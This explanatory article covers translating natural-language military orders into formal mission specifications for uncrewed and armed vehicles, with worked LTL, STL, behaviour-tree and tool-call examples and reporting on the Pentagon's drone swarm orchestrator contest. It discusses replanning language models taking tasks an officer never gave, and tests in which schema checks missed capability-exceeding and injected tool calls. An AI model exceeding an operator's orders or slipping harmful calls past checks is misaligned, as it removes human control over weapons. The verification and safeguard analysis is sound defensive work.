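# Translating natural-language orders into formal mission specifications for uncrewed systems

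## What does it mean to use a language model only as a translator?

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. Operators have long directed such vehicles by remote control or by entering a plan beforehand, with a list of points on a chart, a speed for each leg and a rule for what to do if the radio link drops. Both methods take training, and remote control requires at least one person per vehicle. Large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made another method possible. The operator speaks or types an order in ordinary words, and software works out how the vehicle should follow it. Designs differ in how much of that work they leave to the language model.

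In the translator design, the most restrictive of the designs, the language model only converts the order into a mission specification, a statement of what the vehicle must, may and must not do, written in a language with fixed syntax and meaning. That language may be a temporal logic (a logic of "always", "eventually" and "until"), a behaviour tree (a tree of conditions and actions that selects what the vehicle does), or a fixed list of commands whose arguments must fit declared types and ranges. Conventional autonomy software then checks the specification, plans a route and steers the vehicle.

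### One order, six stages

Suppose an officer gives this order to an uncrewed, armed patrol boat: "Search the strait, stay out of the fishing zone, report any landing craft, be home before dark, and engage nothing until I confirm it." The order contains five demands, and a human coxswain would need no further instructions.

A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. It can easily make mistakes that are hard to catch at later stages. If engine noise turns "stay out of the fishing zone" into "stay out in the fishing zone", the order is still well formed but means the opposite. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, voice control is probably the hardest part of the US programme it describes, because speech technology still lags behind technology for processing written text.

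The language model does the next step, translation. Its input is the text, usually along with the named areas on the chart, the commands that the boat accepts, and the kinds of object that its camera software can recognise. Its output is a few entries in the specification language. To produce them, the model has to settle what the officer left open. "The strait" and "the fishing zone" each become a polygon on the chart, and "home" becomes a berth or a rendezvous point. "Dark" becomes a clock time, which could be sunset or the later end of twilight. The word "it" in "until I confirm it" has to become one particular contact, every contact of the same kind, or permission to fire in general. Strachan warns in *Team Players*, a trade-press article on natural-language control at sea, that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, while robots require unambiguous tasking.

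A program can then test whether the entries obey the grammar, whether every named area exists, and whether the demands are compatible, for instance whether a boat of this speed can cover the strait and still return by the stated hour. It can show the result to the officer as a map or a plain-English paraphrase, which the officer approves or corrects. The officer gives this approval once, before the boat leaves. It is separate from the confirmation in the last clause of the order, which happens during the mission and concerns a target that nobody had seen when the boat set out.

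The language model plays no part after this point. A planner lays out a search pattern that covers the strait, avoids the fishing zone and leaves enough time and fuel for the trip home. A controller turns the planned track into rudder and throttle settings, correcting many times a second for wind and current. As the vehicle moves, its sensors return data, and a detector, usually itself a learned system, finds or misses the landing craft in those data. The sighting that matters most to the officer therefore depends on the detector, which the translation does not change.

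### Propositions, traces and target classes

Checking a specification by machine requires breaking the mission into atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment. The example needs perhaps half a dozen: the vehicle is in the fishing zone, the detector has found a landing craft, the boat has sent a report, the boat is home, the officer has confirmed this contact, and the boat is engaging this contact.

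A trace is the sequence of states that a mission passes through. It is like a log with one line per minute, each recording which propositions are true. At 14:00, for example, the boat is outside the fishing zone and has found nothing. At 15:10 the detector finds a landing craft, at 15:11 the boat sends its report, and at 18:30 it is home. The specification divides all possible logs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A single line with the boat inside the fishing zone makes a log unacceptable. No single line can violate "Search the strait", so only the complete log shows whether the search took place. The last clause depends on order, so a log fails if the boat engages a contact before the officer has confirmed it.

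A log records what the software registered as true. If the detector misses a landing craft at 15:10, the proposition "the detector has found a landing craft" stays false and the boat sends no report. The log then satisfies the specification completely, even though the officer would call the mission a failure.

The detector also limits which target classes a specification can use. A target class is a category of object that a weapon system is built and tested to recognise and may be allowed to attack. Suppose the boat's detector has eight classes, including "landing craft", "ferry" and "fishing vessel". An order about landing craft matches one of them, but "anything that looks hostile" doesn't, so a translator that can only use the eight must either reject the phrase or substitute the nearest class. If it rejects the phrase, the officer has to clarify the order. If it substitutes a class,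 it produces a valid specification that nobody intended, though one still limited to classes that engineers have tested.

### Three architectures

The translator design has two main alternatives. In one, a language model keeps revising the plan during the mission as sensor reports arrive, and issues new tasks. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a product of this type, Scout AI's Fury, which tasks vehicles in natural language and redirects them when one identifies the target. In the other, end-to-end control, one learned model, or a chain of them, maps words and sensor data to actions with no checkable specification in between.

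| What fixes it | Translator design | Replanning language model | End-to-end control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The specification that the operator approved | The operator's order at first, then the language model's revisions | The learned model, from the words of the order |
| The target | A list of classes, a detector and the operator's confirmation | The language model's selection among reported contacts, inside whatever limits other software enforces | The learned model's response to words and images together |
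| The motion | A conventional planner and controller | Usually the vehicle's own planner and controller | The learned model |

The three designs could respond differently when the boat, halfway through the search, comes upon a car ferry that has lowered its bow ramp onto a beach. Under the translator design, if the detector labels the ferry a landing craft, the boat sends a mistaken report and carries on searching, because the specification permits nothing else. A replanning model that receives the same label might break off the search and follow the ferry, which is a sensible guess at what the officer would want but a task the officer never gave. With end-to-end control, the boat might turn towards the beach, and an engineer investigating why would have no intermediate statement to inspect, only the inputs, the steering commands and the model's internal numbers.

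A vehicle can still adapt during a mission when the language model is used only as a translator. A conventional planner can reroute around a storm or a breakdown as often as necessary without changing the specification, and the officer can give new orders for the model to translate. The model remains only a translator as long as an officer's order triggers each translation. If software instead passes it every new sensor report and asks for an updated specification, the model is replanning, and the operator's approval of the first version does not cover later ones.

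### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

These distinctions became practical for the US military in 2026. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, opened a competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), successor to the Replicator drone-buying programme. The DIU's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus and programming. The officer's order to the patrol boat contains most of these: an effect (search and report), constraints (the fishing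 zone and the hold on engagement) and a time limit.

The sample commands range from nearly mechanical to very demanding. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, in the Los Angeles Times, includes "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", which already specifies the vehicles (uncrewed surface vessels), the distance and the direction. Breaking Defense took two commands from the guidance to industry. The first, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is similarly explicit if the software has a definition of the formation. The second tells vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A line on a chart is easy to encode, but "threat" is a judgement about intent and capability, and a translator must tie it to something that can be determined from sensor data. Strachan cites a fourth command, about shadowing "that vessel" at twenty kilometres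 while avoiding radar exposure, which requires the software to work out which ship the speaker meant and to estimate what other people's radars can detect.

It is unclear how far DIU wanted a translator in the narrow sense. Its announcement uses the word "translate" for the whole path from intent to execution, which would cover all three architectures. NextGen Defense reports a requirement that swarms operate within clearly defined constraints set by the human operator. The translator design suits this requirement well, but other designs could also meet it. AI Spectrum India is more specific, reporting that the submission requirements called for mapping voice input into a universal command format, choosing actions from "platform playbooks" and keeping logs for review. That would come close to using commands from a fixed list, but the report is a secondary paraphrase and therefore weak evidence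 about the whole programme.

Unreliable radio links make it harder to limit a language model to translation. The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes requires the orchestrator to work "under intermittent connectivity", perhaps eventually with no access to the cloud, and to show operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control". Breaking Defense also expected the software to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. A conventional planner can do some of this within a fixed specification, but a contest entrant may find it easier to let a language model do it. Under the patrol boat's original order, if jamming prevents the officer from getting a confirmation through, the boat may not engage, however long the silence lasts.

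The contest was to run for about six months in sprints of growing difficulty. Companies had until 25 January to apply, had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection, and dropped out if they failed to complete a sprint. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases. The first covered only software, and live vehicles were to follow. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Pentagon as describing later stages as "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which The Decoder takes to mean target acquisition and engagement. If that is right, the interface that moves boats five kilometres east would also carry orders to attack by the end of the contest.

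Most public information about the language models in the contest comes from people whom reporters did not name. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (13 February 2026) cited two such people as saying that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide targets. The fuller text in the Los Angeles Times adds firmer evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had not submitted its own bid and that two partners had chosen to include its open-source model in theirs. A document dated 25 January, for a bid led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, assigned the "orchestration" software that controls the drones to another firm, Noda AI. That division of labour fits the translator design, but a graphic in the same document placed OpenAI's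 software in a box labelled "Orchestrator" and described its role as command and control for "Mission Control", which is broader than translation. The restriction may well be real, but nothing public shows how the software would enforce it.

Unnamed people also told Bloomberg that the prospect of chatbots in weapons platforms had alarmed some defence officials, and that generative AI should be limited to translation and kept from controlling drone behaviour. SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's rocket and AI companies, seem not to have accepted that limit, since The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that they were working together across the entire project. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, submitted a proposal while it was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon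 Feud* (2026). Google's entry was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an ethics review. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) attributes the date to a person briefed on the matter and the review to internal records.

Accounts of a demonstration that same month differ on who picked the targets. On 8 January, in an experiment called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Either account could fit the footage. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026)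 says US policy is more accurately read as subordinating lethal autonomous weapons to human judgment, which may be less than direct human control.

By late 2026 the contest had run past its six months without published results. On 19 November the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced that the programme had advanced and said it would release the results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators had tested entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload. No results have come to light since, so there is no public figure for how often any entrant's software misunderstood an order. Even so, DIU is already building on the programme. In a separate contest for armed uncrewed boats, with proposals due on 29 November, it asks for command and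 control compatible with the orchestrator and for human control over arming, firing and aborting, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems*.

The claim to be tested is that using a language model only as a translator keeps the boat's target classes fixed and its behaviour verifiable. If the model can only choose among classes that engineers have built and tested, no wording of an order can add a new kind of object to the list of things the boat may attack. If every order becomes a specification before anything moves, engineers can verify the boat's behaviour against it with methods that predate language models. However, the list of classes must be closed, and it is not closed if the detector has an open vocabulary, meaning it can search for whatever a text phrase describes. The specification also has to match what the officer meant, and its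 propositions have to match what is in the water.

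## Which formal languages can hold a mission order?

The patrol boat's order combines an area to search, a place to avoid, a reaction to an event, a deadline and a condition on the use of force. Specification languages express such orders in different ways. A temporal logic formula describes which missions are acceptable, but not how the boat carries them out. A behaviour tree, a finite-state machine or a list of tool calls sets out what the boat does, and engineers must then check whether the result is acceptable. A planning language describes what each action requires and changes, so that software can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

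### Linear temporal logic

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with operators that refer to time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build the language from two temporal operators, "next" and "until", and derive the others from them. For a log with one line per minute, the operators have these meanings:

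| Formula | Read as | True on a line of the log if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true on the following line |
| p U q | p until q | q is true on this line or a later one, and p is true on every line before that |
| F p | eventually p | p is true on this line or a later one |
| G p | always p | p is true on this line and all later ones |

F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p. A log satisfies a formula if the formula is true on its first line. Operators can also nest. G (p → F q) means that every p has a q at the same moment or later, and F G p means that p becomes true at some point and then stays true. If engineers divide the strait into forty cells, the officer's order becomes:

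```
Search the strait:              F cell1 ∧ F cell2 ∧ ... ∧ F cell40
Stay out of the fishing zone:   G ¬zone
Report any landing craft:       G (found → F report)
Be home before dark:            G (dark → home) ∧ F G home
Engage nothing until I confirm: (¬engage U confirm) ∨ G ¬engage
```

The fourth line needs more than "F home" because the boat starts at its berth, which makes "F home" true before the boat moves. The formula instead requires the boat to be home on every line after dark and at the end of the mission.

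The fifth line is longer because "until" is stricter in LTL than in English. The formula p U q is true only if q happens, so without the line's second half, a patrol on which the officer confirmed nothing would count as a failure even if the boat never fired. The formula also has only one proposition for confirmation, so confirming one contact would allow the boat to engage all the others. Requiring a separate confirmation for each engagement takes two propositions per contact. An LTL formula has a fixed list of propositions, so engineers must decide before departure how many contacts the boat can track.

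Plain LTL has no clock, so a report sent by the boat four hours after the sighting still satisfies G (found → F report). If every line of the log covers the same length of time, engineers can count minutes by chaining "next" operators, but at one line per minute a two-hour limit would need 120 of them. The deadline works in LTL only because other software reads the clock and sets the proposition "dark".

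Standard LTL is also defined over endless traces, but a patrol ends. The finite-trace version, LTLf, has the same syntax, but its traces have a last line, which changes what some formulas mean. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong "next", which is false on the last line, from a weak "next", which is true there. The meaning of G F p changes more. On an endless trace, it means that p keeps recurring, and engineers use it for patrols. On a finite trace, it requires only that p hold on the last line, so a boat ordered to keep visiting a buoy could satisfy the formula by going there once, at the end. LTLf is also strictly less expressive than regular expressions, according to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). For example, a regular expression can require a radio check on every second line and allow anything in between, which LTLf cannot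 do.

How much a formula expresses also depends on the choice of propositions. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) included an action called "avoid" in their search-and-rescue test data because "avoid" in an order usually means "always not". The patrol boat's rule could become either G ¬zone or a proposition called "avoiding_zone". A checker can test the first against the boat's position, but the second is only a flag, and the software that sets it determines what counts as avoiding the zone.

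### What it costs to check an LTL formula

The check that needs the least computation compares a formula with an existing log, line by line. A harder check, satisfiability, determines whether any log could satisfy the formula, and so exposes orders that contradict themselves. For LTLf this problem is PSPACE-complete, as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) recounts. Solving it takes polynomial memory but, with every known algorithm, exponential time in the worst case. Capping the log's length lowers the complexity to NP-complete, and a patrol that must end by nightfall has such a cap.

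Model checking needs a model of the boat and its surroundings as well as the formula. The model consists of states and the possible moves between them. Model checking either proves that every path through the model satisfies the formula or produces a counterexample, a specific path that violates it. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, but *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the size of the formula and linear in the size of the model.

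Since formulas tend to be short, the size of the model usually determines how much computation checking takes. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls the difficulty state explosion, because the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. A boat on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 positions. Adding thirty yes-or-no variables, such as fuel warnings, radio links and contacts, raises the total to about ten trillion states. Model checkers therefore represent large sets of states symbolically instead of listing them.

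Checking the search clause takes less computation than its forty cells suggest, because a checker can test each "eventually" separately. A planner has to find one route that satisfies them all. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) reports that translating an LTLf formula into the automaton that synthesis tools use can increase its size doubly exponentially.

### Signal temporal logic

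Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with measurements and thresholds, and attaches a time interval to each operator. Suppose that the boat leaves at 13:00 and that darkness falls at 20:00, which is minute 420. With distances in metres, the order becomes:

```
Search the strait:              F[0,420] (dist_cell1 ≤ 500) ∧ ... ∧ F[0,420] (dist_cell40 ≤ 500)
Stay out of the fishing zone:   G[0,480] (dist_zone ≥ 200)
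Report any landing craft:       G[0,420] (found → F[0,5] report)
Be home before dark:            G[420,480] (dist_home ≤ 50)
Engage nothing until I confirm: (¬engage U[0,480] confirm) ∨ G[0,480] ¬engage
```

The report now has a five-minute limit, and the deadline is a clock time. But the officer never mentioned five minutes or a 200-metre margin around the fishing zone. Every such number has to come from an engineer beforehand or from the language model during translation.

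In return, STL gives a robustness value, which measures how comfortably the boat keeps a rule or how badly it breaks it. For a rule of the form "value at least threshold", it is the value minus the threshold, as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out. Five readings from the patrol might look like this:

| Time | 14:00 | 14:01 | 14:02 | 14:03 | 14:04 |
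|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the fishing zone (m) | 650 | 420 | 260 | 310 | 540 |
| Distance minus 200 (m) | 450 | 220 | 60 | 110 | 340 |

"Always" takes the smallest of these values, so the rule has a robustness of 60 over the five minutes, meaning that the boat kept it with 60 metres to spare. If the reading at 14:02 had been 150, the result would have been −50, a violation, although the boat would still have been outside the zone. "Eventually" takes the largest value. If the boat passed the centre of a search cell at distances of 900, 700, 450, 600 and 800 metres, its closest reading, 450 metres, was 50 metres inside the 500-metre limit, so the robustness is 50. "And" takes the smaller of the values of its two parts, which gives 50 for both rules together. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the rule and a negative value means that it doesn't, while *Privacy-Preserving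 Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive.

The robustness figure reflects only the recorded readings. At 20 knots the boat covers about 617 metres in a minute, so it could in principle have gone to the edge of the zone and back between 14:02 and 14:03 without this appearing in the table. Robustness also does not measure duration, so one minute at 50 metres inside the margin scores −50, the same as an hour. Rules with different units are hard to combine because "and" keeps only the smallest value. A report flag of 1 or −1 will nearly always be smaller than a distance in metres, so the distance is discarded unless engineers rescale it.

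Computing robustness for a recorded mission takes only subtraction and comparison. But Tumova and colleagues describe verifying an STL formula for every possible mission as generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They suggest metric temporal logic as a compromise because it keeps the time limits but uses true-or-false propositions, so discrete methods still apply. STL is therefore more useful for monitoring a boat under way or optimising a route over a limited period than for proving properties of all possible behaviour.

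### Behaviour trees and finite-state machines

Behaviour trees come from computer games, where developers used them to control non-player characters. In the version that Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, describe, the software re-evaluates the tree from its root at every "tick", a regular signal that might come several times a second. Each node returns success, failure or running. The leaves are checks, such as "is the battery low?", and actions, such as "sail home". Among the inner nodes, a sequence works through its children in order and stops at the first that returns failure or running. A selector also goes in order but stops at the first that returns success or running, so its earlier children have priority. The officer's order might become this tree:

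```
Selector
 1. Sequence: [unreported landing craft?]         then  send report
 2. Sequence: [time to turn for home?]            then  sail home outside the fishing zone
 3. Sequence: [officer has confirmed a contact?]  then  engage that contact
 4. Sequence: [cells left to search?]             then  sail the next leg outside the fishing zone
 5. Sail home outside the fishing zone
```

This tree can leave the boat in the strait after dark, though an officer who read it would probably approve it. If the boat finds a landing craft while an enemy is jamming the radio, "Send report" returns running while it waits for an acknowledgement, so the selector stops at branch 1 on every tick and never reaches branch 2. Swapping the two branches gets the boat home on time, but once it has turned for home it no longer reports any landing craft it passes.

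A programmer can fix this with a parallel node, which runs several children on each tick, but nothing in the tree marks the first two versions as faulty. The tree lists what to do in each circumstance and contains no statement of what must hold over the whole mission. Even the fishing zone appears only as a property of three separate actions, and the tree would still be valid if one of them lacked it. Branch 3 also goes beyond the order. The officer prohibited engagement before confirmation but didn't say that confirmation is an instruction to fire. The LTL formula permits firing after confirmation without requiring it, whereas the tree has to include the action or omit it.

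Engineers prove properties of a behaviour tree by converting it into a state model and checking that model against temporal-logic formulas. BehaVerify, a tool built by Serbinowska and colleagues, passes the tree, a description of its environment and the formulas to an existing model checker, nuXmv. Their method compresses a whole tick into one step of the model, whereas a naive conversion uses one step for each node the tick visits. On a test tree with 263 nodes, the naive version took 53 seconds to check a formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL, and exceeded a five-minute limit on an LTL formula. The compressed version took 0.11 seconds for the CTL formula and 4.27 seconds for the LTL formula. At 2,055 nodes, the compressed version took about two seconds for CTL and two and a half minutes for LTL, on an ordinary six-core processor.

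These times suggest that a patrol boat's tree, with perhaps a few dozen nodes, is quite practical to check as long as its variables are few and coarse. A tree of just over thirty nodes for a drone moving in three dimensions took 87 seconds to check against a single rule about the drone's height. Storing the tree's memory in shared variables instead of in the nodes cut this to half a second. BT2Fiacre, the tool for which other researchers had designed the original example, timed out on both versions.

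The same drone tree contained a fault much like the jammed report. The drone should land when its battery becomes critical, but if the tree was already responding to a low battery, it resumed that response and skipped the check for a critical one. The original specification didn't mention the battery, so nobody had found the fault through proof. Serbinowska and colleagues found it because checks were fast enough for them to try more properties.

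CTL is useful because it can express what remains possible. For a drone that chooses its direction arbitrarily, nuXmv rejects the claim that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, since it might shuttle north and south forever, but confirms that it could always still reach the goal. An officer might well want the second kind of guarantee, such as that the boat can at every moment still get home before dark. LTL can't express this because its formulas are evaluated on one trace at a time.

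Serbinowska and colleagues also checked trees that contain a neural network, on a grid of 10 by 10 squares with 22 obstacles. They trained two small networks to steer a drone. One made no errors on its training data, and the other was right 99.95% of the time. Both provably avoided every obstacle, but only the one with no training errors provably reached its goals, because the other could stop and stay where it was. The tool tabulated each network's choice for all 10,000 combinations of position and goal, which won't work for networks that take camera images as input. All these proofs assume that the surroundings stay still during a tick and that nodes return instantly.

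An earlier paper on the tool, *BehaVerify* (2022), applied it to an underwater robot's controller in a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) runs the formal model itself on the robot, which removes one way the program could differ from what was proved.

A finite-state machine expresses much the same content as a behaviour tree, but as a set of modes with transitions between them. The patrol boat might have five modes: searching, reporting, returning, engaging and moored. Five modes allow up to 20 transitions and ten modes up to 90, and a designer must consider each one, which is partly why behaviour trees have replaced hand-written state machines in much of robotics. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) defends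 the older form because events trigger its transitions, which avoids the overhead of constant ticking, and because its graph may take any shape, while a tree must have a root and a single parent for every other node. A state machine is also close to the model that a checker needs. But like a tree, it contains no statement of what the mission as a whole must satisfy.

### Planning languages

Tumova and colleagues list the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) among the alternatives to temporal logic. A PDDL file describes actions by their preconditions and effects, along with a starting state and a goal. For the patrol boat, the action "search cell 12" would require the boat to be in cell 12 and would make "cell 12 searched" true. The goal would be to have forty cells searched and the boat at its berth. The file would contain no move into the fishing zone.

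"Report any landing craft" fits classical planning badly, because classical planning assumes that the planner knows the starting state and that nothing unexpected happens, and the officer doesn't know whether there are any landing craft. Later versions of PDDL add durations, quantities such as fuel, constraints on the whole plan, and weighted preferences. Even in the simplest propositional form, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, though planners often find one quickly. Checking a plan is easy, because a program only has to apply each action in turn and confirm that its preconditions hold.

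### Restricted tool calls

Restricted tool calls are the simplest of the candidates and the closest to what commercial language models already produce. The order might become five of them:

```
set_exclusion(area="fishing_zone")
set_return(place="home_berth", latest="20:00")
set_report(class="landing_craft")
set_engagement(rule="confirm_each_contact")
search(area="strait")
```

A schema declares which arguments each call takes and which values they may have. If the schema limits "class" to the detector's eight classes, a program can reject any other value, such as "anything that looks hostile", before the boat moves. That phrase would be valid if "class" could be any string. Military message standards for uncrewed vehicles rely on typed fields in the same way.

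No single call specifies order or duration. "Search the strait" doesn't specify what must happen first, or whether an exclusion the officer set earlier still applies. In this list, the code that executes set_exclusion determines whether the exclusion lasts for the whole mission or only for the next movement. The language model's output can therefore look precise even though most of its meaning depends on software the officer never sees.

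In JSON Schema, the usual language for such declarations, fields are optional by default, and validators ignore any field whose name they don't recognise (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023, *Validation of Modern JSON Schema*). Suppose the boat instead had a single search call with an optional field called "avoid". If the language model misspelled the field as "aviod", the call would pass validation, and the mission would lose its instruction to avoid the fishing zone. A schema can prevent this by requiring the field and forbidding unlisted ones.

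Checking a call against a schema is fast. Attouche and colleagues showed that it takes polynomial time for older versions of JSON Schema. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the 2020 version because of dynamic references, which let one schema redefine parts of another. This matters little for a boat, because its schema stays the same from one order to the next, and validation against a fixed schema remains polynomial even with dynamic references. Schema writers also use dynamic references very rarely, according to *Blaze* (2025).

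Validation alone provides less protection than its speed and certainty suggest. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) cites tests of another protocol, designed for small devices, on 675 tool calls from five language models. Plain schema checks under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, rejected none of 138 attempts to exceed the permitted capabilities and 1% of attempts to smuggle in instructions. A stricter list, which also declared capabilities and numerical ranges, rejected all of the first kind and 78% of the second. Schema checks can miss harmful calls because such calls can have a valid form. For example, a call to engage contact 7 has the right type whether or not the officer has confirmed that contact.

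Software that executes the calls therefore has to track the state of the mission. Ramos Silva and Burke's system, DroneServer, offers a language model 98 drone commands but treats the model as an untrusted commander. The server checks each command, asks for confirmation of dangerous ones and enforces a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross. In 110 simulated attempts to violate the geofence, no aircraft left the permitted area. A fixed script completed a 37.8-minute mission, but when a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute the failures in multi-step missions largely to a design that kept the mission's goal and progress only in the model's working text. They conclude that the component holding the state should also report on it.

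### A catalogue of common missions

Even experts make mistakes when writing temporal logic by hand. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), but this also accepts a robot that goes to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. Excluding that route requires a second clause, ¬office U kitchen. To let engineers reuse tested formulas, Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and derived a catalogue of 22 patterns from them. Their tool, PsAlM, lets a user combine patterns in structured English and generates the logic.

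The patrol boat's order needs only a few catalogue entries. Searching is a "visit", staying out of the fishing zone is a "global avoidance", reporting is a "delayed reaction", and being home whenever it is dark is an "instantaneous reaction". The nearest entry for the last clause is "past avoidance", which keeps a robot out of a place until some condition holds. Its template uses the strict "until", so if an engineer copied it, the mission would fail unless the officer gave confirmation. A catalogue reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

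Menghi and colleagues tested coverage on 436 requirements, nearly all from robot applications written in a tool called Spectra. They could express 370 with the patterns, and they added new ones in response to the other 66. They also report that the patterns cover 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas, or 92%. That figure is somewhat generous, because only 424 of the 1,216 Spectra formulas matched a pattern or a simple combination in the first pass. The rest came from adding variants to the catalogue, rewriting formulas and counting 127 plain statements about the starting state.

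The researchers' disagreements are more relevant to a translator. Two of them read each of the 436 requirements independently, and 102 were ambiguous to at least one reader. Of the 268 that both considered clear and expressible, they chose the same patterns for 112 and different ones for 156. Since two specialists using the same short catalogue differed on more than half of the clear cases, a language model's choice of formula is worth checking even when the order seems plain.

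### Purpose, proportion and judgement

Some parts of an order, including its purpose, have no good encoding in any of these languages. A human coxswain who saw soldiers boarding ordinary barges would report it, because the officer evidently wants warning of a landing. The specification contains a rule about landing craft but not the reason for it. Engineers can add a rule about barges, but only if they think of barges beforehand.

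Proportion is hard to express for a related reason. Suppose the boat can avoid a collision only by cutting across a corner of the fishing zone for thirty seconds. LTL treats this the same as spending a whole afternoon in the zone. STL measures how far the boat went in but not for how long. PDDL's preferences and the weighted versions of STL that Tumova and colleagues mention let a designer rank rules by importance, but somebody must still decide in advance how many metres inside the zone count as much as ten minutes of darkness. Proportionality in the law of war compares expected harm to civilians with military advantage, and there are no agreed units for that comparison.

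"Use your judgement" is even harder to express formally. A formula can leave a choice open, but the planner then picks the option that minimises some quantity, usually distance, time or fuel. That rarely matches what an officer means by judgement. A translator given this phrase can ask the officer for a rule or leave the choice to the planner, and it should at least make clear which it has done.

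Designers can combine languages for the parts of an order that have an encoding. A boat might run on a behaviour tree that engineers have checked against LTL formulas, use STL to monitor its margins at sea, and accept only typed tool calls from the language model.

| Formalism | What it expresses | Available checks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL and LTLf | Order, avoidance and reaction over a whole mission; no clock | Satisfiability and model checking, both PSPACE-complete; quick checks of recorded logs | Mission rules, proofs, input to synthesis |
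| STL | The same, with time limits and measured quantities | Robustness of a recorded or planned route; general verification undecidable | Monitoring, route optimisation |
| Behaviour tree | What to do next, by priority; no overall requirement | Conversion to a state model, then LTL or CTL; seconds to minutes in published tests | Robot control |
| Finite-state machine | Modes and the events that switch between them; no overall requirement | Model checking, with little conversion | Control with few modes |
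| PDDL | Preconditions and effects of actions, and a goal; weak on surprises | Whether a plan exists, PSPACE-complete in the basic form; easy checks of a finished plan | Sequencing tasks |
| Restricted tool calls | Single commands with typed arguments; no order or duration | Type, range and list membership, in polynomial time for a fixed schema | Interface between a language model and a vehicle |

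## How does a language model turn an order into a specification?

A language model can write the patrol boat's whole LTL formula in a single step, but many recent translators divide the work into several. A program or a person can then inspect the output of each step.

### The patrol order, step by step

The first step is lifting. The software finds the phrases that stand for atomic propositions and replaces them with placeholders:

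```
[p1], stay out of [p2], [p3] any [p4], be [p5] before [p6], and [p7] nothing until [p8].

p1 = "Search the strait"     p5 = "home"
p2 = "the fishing zone"      p6 = "dark"
p3 = "report"                p7 = "engage"
p4 = "landing craft"         p8 = "I confirm it"
```

With the boats and straits gone, the sentence looks much like an order to a warehouse robot, so a translator can learn to handle it from examples in other fields. The next step translates it:

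```
F p1 ∧ G ¬p2 ∧ G (p4 → F p3) ∧ G (p6 → p5) ∧ F G p5 ∧ ((¬p7 U p8) ∨ G ¬p7)
```

Grounding then links each placeholder to something the boat can compute, such as the forty search cells, the fishing zone's polygon or a detector class. Lifting has put "it" inside the single placeholder p8, so one confirmation still covers every contact, as in the hand-written formula.

Grounding can also go wrong without any visible sign. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates orders into LTL and works out which places a free-form description refers to. Its planner's correctness guarantee assumes that the translated formula, the grounding and the modelled actions are right. If the system picks the wrong polygon for the fishing zone, the planner will guarantee that the boat avoids that polygon, but the boat could still enter the real fishing zone.

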